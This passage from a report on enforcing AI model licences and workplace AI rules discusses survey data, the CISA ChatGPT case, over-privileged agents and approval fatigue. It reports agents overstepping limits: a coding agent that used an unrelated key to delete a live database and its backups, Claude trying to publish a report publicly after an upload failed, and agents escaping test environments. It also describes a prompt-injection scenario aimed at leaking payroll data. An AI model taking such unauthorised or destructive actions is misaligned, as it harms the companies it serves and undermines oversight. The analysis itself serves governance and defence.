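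| Copyleft (derived work must carry the same licence) | 25.3% |
| Share-alike (a similar condition) | 1.7% |
| Machine learning licence with restrictions on use | 0.4% |

About four in 1,000 repositories built on models with use restrictions kept those restrictions. Repositories kept copyleft terms about 60 times as often, even though these are also inconvenient, possibly because programmers have known copyleft licences for decades, while licences written for AI models are new to most of them.

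The 0.4% does not mean that 99.6% of users do something forbidden. If a programmer builds a recipe app on a restricted model and leaves out the terms, she may have broken a duty to pass them on, but nobody has used the model to cause harm. However, the next person to reuse her code may not know that the restrictions exist.

Licences also change as people adapt one model to make another. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about two million models on Hugging Face and found 162 types of licence. As models were adapted, their licences generally shifted from commercial to permissive or copyleft ones. Google's licence for its Gemma models requires anyone who passes on a Gemma model, or a model derived from one, to include a copy of the agreement.

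Some of this drift may be due to carelessness. The same study found that model descriptions get shorter with each generation, and that more of them contain phrases like "automatically generated". Someone who uploads a model with an automatically written description may never have looked at the licence.

A developer who noticed a violation might not be able to do much about it. Licences for open models usually rely on copyright, and it is unclear whether copyright covers model weights, according to *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024). *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) adds that someone who receives only a model's output never agreed to any terms. It gives the example of companies that modified open models to make sexual images of people without their consent. The San Francisco City Attorney sued them, but the models' creators did not.

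*Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* nevertheless predicts that most private companies will comply, because ignoring a licence carries a legal risk even if a court might not enforce it. This is plausible for a bank with a legal department but much less so for an anonymous hobbyist. The 0.4% figure also casts some doubt on the prediction, although many repositories belong to individuals and small projects that never consult a lawyer.

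Platforms that host models can sometimes enforce a licence themselves. *Moderating Model Marketplaces* (2023) describes how Hugging Face removed a model that imitated the singing voice of the Chinese leader Xi Jinping. The company's staff cited a clause in the underlying software's licence, which they took to prohibit the model's political use. Hugging Face's public list of removal requests from governments and industry had only ten entries by November 2023. Removing a model from the site stops new downloads there, but people who already have a copy can keep using it and upload it elsewhere.

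## Do workplaces enforce their rules on AI tools and agents?

An employer has much more control over how its staff use AI than a developer has over strangers who download its model. It owns the computers, decides who can open which files, and can dismiss people who ignore its policy. The evidence on whether employers enforce their AI rules comes mainly from surveys, most of them by companies that sell security software or advice. These companies benefit if the problem looks serious, so their exact percentages deserve some caution.

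### Tools that nobody approved

Managers and employees give different answers about unapproved AI tools. Help Net Security's *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (2026) describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers at companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, 31% of whom reported that such tools were in use. The figure was 33% in a survey by the software company OneTrust, according to Help Net Security's *Your employees are already using AI tools you never approved* (2026). But Okta's *AI Agents at Work 2026* (2026) reports that 52% of employees admitted using AI tools without approval, often through personal accounts, while 95% of executives in the same survey were confident that staff used AI responsibly.

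The gap is wider than these figures suggest, because a manager needs to know of only one person using an unapproved tool to report that it happens. If just one employee in ten used unapproved tools, and these people were spread randomly across teams, about 65% of teams of ten would include at least one. Yet only about a third of managers reported any unapproved use. The surveys covered different companies, and Okta's employees worked mainly with data, so they may use AI more than most people. Even so, managers are probably unaware of much of the unapproved use.

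Some staff don't know what the rules are. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, 57% of knowledge workers say their company's AI policies are unclear, hard to find or non-existent. Others know the risk but use AI tools anyway. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, a mid-level manager at a Canadian healthcare company said, "I do upload our business and company information to my AI app." The manager understood the security implications but thought blocking access didn't work.

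Faster tool approval might help this manager, but a clearer policy would do little. In the same survey, 87% of respondents wanted faster authorisation of AI projects, and 91% of those also wanted more effective control. The two goals can conflict, but staff have less reason to avoid asking for approval if the company answers in two days instead of two months.

It is harder to tell how much harm unapproved tools cause. EY's *Autonomous AI adoption surges at tech companies as oversight falls behind* (2026) reports a poll of 500 US technology leaders in which 45% reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data through unauthorised AI tools in the past year. The figure doesn't separate confirmed leaks from suspected ones, and many companies may be unable to confirm whether a leak occurred. ITPro's *UK firms left in the dark over what workers are sharing* reports that 67% of organisations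 in a survey by the security company SailPoint could not account for what their staff shared with AI tools.

### ChatGPT at the US cybersecurity agency

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) defends the US government's civilian networks. In January 2026 Politico reported that its acting director, Madhu Gottumukkala, had uploaded contracting documents to the public version of ChatGPT the previous summer. None of the files was classified, but some were marked "for official use only", a label the government puts on sensitive material it does not intend to release.

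Soon after he arrived in May 2025, Gottumukkala asked CISA's Office of the Chief Information Officer for special permission to use ChatGPT, according to ThreatBeat's *Trump's acting cyber chief uploaded sensitive files*, which reprints part of the Politico story. CISA's parent department, Homeland Security, blocked the tool for its other employees at the time. TechRepublic's *Trump's Acting Cyber Chief Allegedly Leaked Data to ChatGPT* adds that the uploads set off internal security alerts and led to a department review. Both accounts rely on four unnamed officials.

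CISA replied that Gottumukkala had used ChatGPT under a temporary exception, which some other employees also had, and that he had stopped in mid-July 2025. This contradicts the officials' timeline. IBTimes UK's *Cyber Chief Madhu Gottumukkala Caught in ChatGPT Scandal* says it disproved the timeline, but an agency's statement about its own director is not proof.

The exception makes it unclear whether Gottumukkala broke a rule, because permission to use ChatGPT may not have included permission to give it sensitive documents. CISA called his access "short-term and limited". Grassley (2026), the chairman of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked in a letter what those limits were, whether anyone had given Gottumukkala guidance on them, which documents he had uploaded, and whether anyone had contacted OpenAI about removing the files.

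The technical controls seem to have worked fairly well, since the agency blocked the tool by default and its alerts flagged the uploads. The weak point was probably the exception made for the head of the agency. He had asked one of the agency's own offices for permission, and an official there would have found it awkward to refuse him or question what he planned to upload. An exception that listed the permitted documents and expired automatically would have been easier to enforce.

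### A policy at almost every company

The people responsible for a company's AI governance process sometimes skip it themselves. In a US survey by the accounting and consulting firm EY, 47% of AI decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed its governance processes to deploy AI faster (Gonzalez, 2026, *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*).

EY surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than $1 billion, according to Neely (2026) in *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey*. Of these, 98% had a formal AI governance policy, but 26% could not detect unauthorised AI agents in their systems. The 47% figure for companies that rushed a launch or skipped reviews does not separate those that did so once from those that do so every month. It is also unclear from Neely's summary whether the 47% is a share of all 202 people (about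 95) or only of the 91% whose companies were testing or using agents (about 86).

Some companies stay within their own rules even when they deploy AI before their governance is ready. In an IBM survey of more than 3,200 executives in Europe and the Middle East, 56% said they continued within agreed risk limits when AI deployment outpaced their governance, and about a third said they waited until their governance was ready (IT-Online's *AI agents are testing corporate governance* (2026)). Continuing is a decision to accept a risk if someone with the authority to set those limits agreed to them beforehand, but it is closer to a bypass if the company agreed to them only after the product had a launch date.

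Neely also reports that 92% of companies that put deployments through a formal assurance review found problems, and that the reviews changed decisions about deployment. EY (2026) sells assurance services, so it has a reason to publicise this result. Companies may also choose their riskiest projects for review, so the rate for ordinary projects could be lower.

Delinea, a company that sells access-control products, ran a larger survey that compared policies with practice more directly. Delinea (2026) surveyed two groups at organisations with at least 500 employees that already used AI, in eight countries:

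| Finding | Share | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| The organisation has a formal policy on what data AI tools and agents may access | 99.7% | 2,254 IT and security leaders |
| The organisation checks AI access against the policy in real time | About 51% | The same leaders |
| The employee has bypassed the required approval process for using AI "at some point" | 76% | 2,250 employees outside IT |

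Only about seven of the 2,254 leaders had no policy, so asking a company whether it has one reveals almost nothing about its security. Asking about real-time checks is much more informative because companies' answers split roughly in half.

The 76% depends heavily on the words "at some point", which cover both someone who skipped a form once and someone who never fills one in. Help Net Security's *AI agents keep access to company data after their work is done* describes the question slightly more narrowly, as bypassing approval to use AI tools on work systems. Clubic's *Qui a donné à l’IA l’accès aux données sensibles ?* reports that 48% of the employees always or regularly used AI to access company data without formal approval, which is a better measure of ordinary practice.

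Sixty per cent of these employees said they had felt pressure from work to use AI on sensitive data when they weren't sure it was allowed. Because the leaders and employees answered separate surveys, the figures don't show whether people bypass approval less often at companies that check access in real time. That comparison would be a good test of the kind of product Delinea sells.

### An agent with ten years of access

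Rules on AI agents are harder to enforce than rules on chatbots, because an agent can open files, change them and send them elsewhere. Its access often depends on the person who starts it.

Suppose an accountant has moved from payroll to purchasing to managing budgets over ten years at a company. Nobody removed her old access when she changed roles, so her account can open 200,000 files. She asks an AI agent to summarise a folder of 40 supplier contracts. The agent connects through her account, so it can open all 200,000 files, although it needs only those 40.

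Her unused access was less dangerous while only she had it. Opening all 200,000 files at 100 a day would take her 2,000 working days, or about eight years. An agent might do it in hours. One of the contracts could also contain a prompt injection, which is hidden text meant to make the agent do something, such as find the payroll records and send them to an outside address. If the agent could open only the contracts folder, the attack could expose at most the 40 contracts in it.

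The accountant reads the summary and forgets about the agent, but its connection to her account still works. A month later, anyone who takes over that connection can also reach the payroll records. She may not have broken any rule, since she was allowed to open all those files and the policy may not mention what her agent can open.

The company failed to apply least privilege when it granted the access, while the agent used it, and after the task ended. Delinea's September survey suggests that all three failures are common:

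| Stage | What least privilege requires | What IT leaders reported |
|---|---|---|
| Granting | The agent can open one folder | In about half of cases, agents act with their user's permissions |
| Use | The system checks each file that the agent tries to open | 19% noticed the latest access beyond an agent's scope as it happened, and 55% took a day or longer |
| Removal | Access ends with the task | 42% have no automatic way to remove it when a session ends |

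Granting access to AI agents and tools goes wrong partly because people already have too much access themselves. In a survey of more than 2,900 security decision-makers by Palo Alto Networks (2026), another security vendor, 96% said people's accounts had access far beyond what their jobs required. Agents that inherit these permissions get the same excess access. The person with the authority to approve a connection may also never hear about it. Clubic reports that 34% of the IT leaders surveyed by Delinea said the most recent access for an AI tool was granted by a business team without oversight or by an employee without formal approval.

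In an earlier survey by Delinea (2026), 59% of organisations said they had no workable alternative to giving agents and other automated accounts standing access, meaning high-level permissions that stay on all the time. One alternative would be to give the accountant's agent its own temporary account, limited to the contracts folder and expiring after an hour. Delinea sells software for this, but the idea is sound. However, somebody has to specify the folder for every task. If that requires a form and a two-day wait, the accountant will probably connect the agent to her own account again, much as the Israeli interns borrowed passwords while they waited for their own.

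Limits on use matter most when an agent meets an obstacle. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS was working in a test environment when its credentials failed. According to Clubic, it found a key unrelated to its task and used it to delete the company's live database and backups in nine seconds. Noticing the problem within a minute would have been too late, but a key that worked only in the test environment would have prevented the damage.

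Such failures seem common, though most are probably less dramatic. According to Delinea's press release, 87% of organisations had confirmed or suspected cases in the past year of an AI tool or agent accessing sensitive data beyond its intended scope. Clubic reports that about three-quarters of these were confirmed, which would be about 65% of all the organisations. Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026) also suggests that such failures are common.

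Companies can fail to remove an agent's access even when they try. Help Net Security reports that some organisations can cancel an agent's credentials immediately but need longer to end a session that is already running. Others rely on employees to disconnect their tools, or leave access on until the next audit. In a Delinea (2026) survey of 1,000 senior finance staff, a sizable share of those using AI reported agents that kept running after the person who deployed them had left the company.

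Of these finance staff, 95% were confident that their access controls would withstand an outside audit, though 26% had findings about access that recurred in consecutive years. The people answering for a company's controls may therefore be describing what they hope is true. The same caution applies to EY's *Organizations with connected AI agent controls more likely to report greater savings* (2026), in which 65% of business and government leaders said they could immediately stop an agent or revoke its access. A company could easily check this by starting a harmless agent and timing how long staff take to shut it down.

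### How often do people read an approval prompt?

Another way to limit an agent is to make it ask a person before each action. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, long asked by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the result as "approval fatigue, where people stop paying close attention to what they're approving".

Users approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). An earlier Anthropic figure, quoted in Resilient Cyber's *The human in the loop illusion*, was 93%. A high approval rate doesn't prove that people have stopped reading, because most commands are safe and a careful reviewer would approve those too. The same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. This suggests they read plans more carefully, though people also have more opinions about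 a plan than about a single command.

In a better test, a research company hired by Anthropic gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through, replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 of them (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Approval therefore seems to become more of a habit within the first 50 prompts. This fits the idea of a compliance budget, in which each small task uses up some of a person's patience. But about 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even early in a session, which fatigue can't explain. Some may not have understood the command, and others may have assumed that an official-looking prompt was safe.

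The testers also had less to lose than a real developer, because they were working in a test environment, not on their own code. They knew someone was evaluating them, though not on what, which might have made them more careful. A developer protecting her company's database might do better than 13.6%, but she might also be in more of a hurry and do worse.

Anthropic used the study to compare human reviewers with "auto mode", in which a separate program checks each action and blocks risky ones. The program blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. The human reviewers caught only six of the 116 it missed, so a tired human reviewer adds very little as a second check.

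Anthropic published these results when it made auto mode the default for many customers in August 2026, so it had an interest in a favourable comparison. Its evidence from real use is weaker than the experiment, because users chose which mode to work in and may have used the two modes for different kinds of work. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

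Many users had already found ways round the prompts. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking. Many of these rules allowed any program written in a language such as Python, which in practice allows almost everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off. Engineers at the payroll company Gusto were tempted to switch them off too, until the company adopted auto mode.

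Switching off approval prompts isn't always a violation. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a copy of an Anthropic study, points out that Claude Code asked users to approve every action by default, so some of the shift may be users adjusting the product to their preferences. Someone working on a hobby project can decide how much risk to take, but if an employer's policy requires a person to review each command, switching off the prompts defeats that control. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often during complex tasks, according to Digital Watch Observatory's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, so they seem to supervise it differently rather than ignore it.

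Anthropic still recommends that a person review important changes to live systems. This makes more sense than asking for approval of every action, because a developer who sees three prompts a day has time to read them. The company then has to make sure that those prompts cover the changes that most need review.

### Which human causes carry over to agents?

Fatigue largely does not explain how AI agents behave. Auto mode blocked about the same share of dangerous commands however long the session had lasted, while the testers got worse as time went on. Embarrassment and courtesy to colleagues, which help explain why hospital staff leave sessions open for each other, also explain little of what an agent does.

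Punishment doesn't work on an agent either, since it has no job or clearance to lose. Any penalty has to fall on the person who launched the agent or gave it access. But only 36% of the IT leaders Delinea surveyed said they could always trace an AI tool's access to sensitive data back to the person who authorised it. At the other companies, an employee who connects an agent carelessly has less reason to fear punishment, as did the CIA developers who shared passwords.

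AI agents, like people, face conflicts between rules and tasks. Nurses work around a slow login because they have a patient to treat. Developers train agents to complete tasks, so an agent that meets a barrier may try another route. The agent at PocketOS did this by using the key it found. At Anthropic, after an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the same report on a public code-sharing site, but auto mode blocked it. The agents that escaped OpenAI's test environments are a more extreme example.

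Agents can also break a rule because nobody has told them about it. This is easier to fix with agents than with staff, because a company can include its policy in an agent's instructions every time it starts, whereas few employees reread a policy daily. Including the policy won't help much if it is vague. Someone at Anthropic asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a role with full control of the cloud account. Because the request was clear, auto mode could compare it with the role and block the mismatch.

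Normalisation of deviance mostly affects the people in charge of the agents. An agent with no memory of past sessions can't become more confident after a year without harm, but the accountant can. After 200 harmless summaries, she will probably see no reason to disconnect it. Her manager may not either, especially if he has his own deadline.

Agents are also more alike than staff are. If a fraudulent email has a 5% chance of fooling any one employee, sending it to 500 employees will fool about 25. If a hidden instruction fools one of 500 copies of an agent, it may fool most of the others, because they run the same model with the same settings. An attacker can also practise on his own copy first. The company can correct all 500 agents with one change to their settings, but only after it learns of the trick. Some of Delinea's employees who saw an AI tool access more than they expected never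 reported it.
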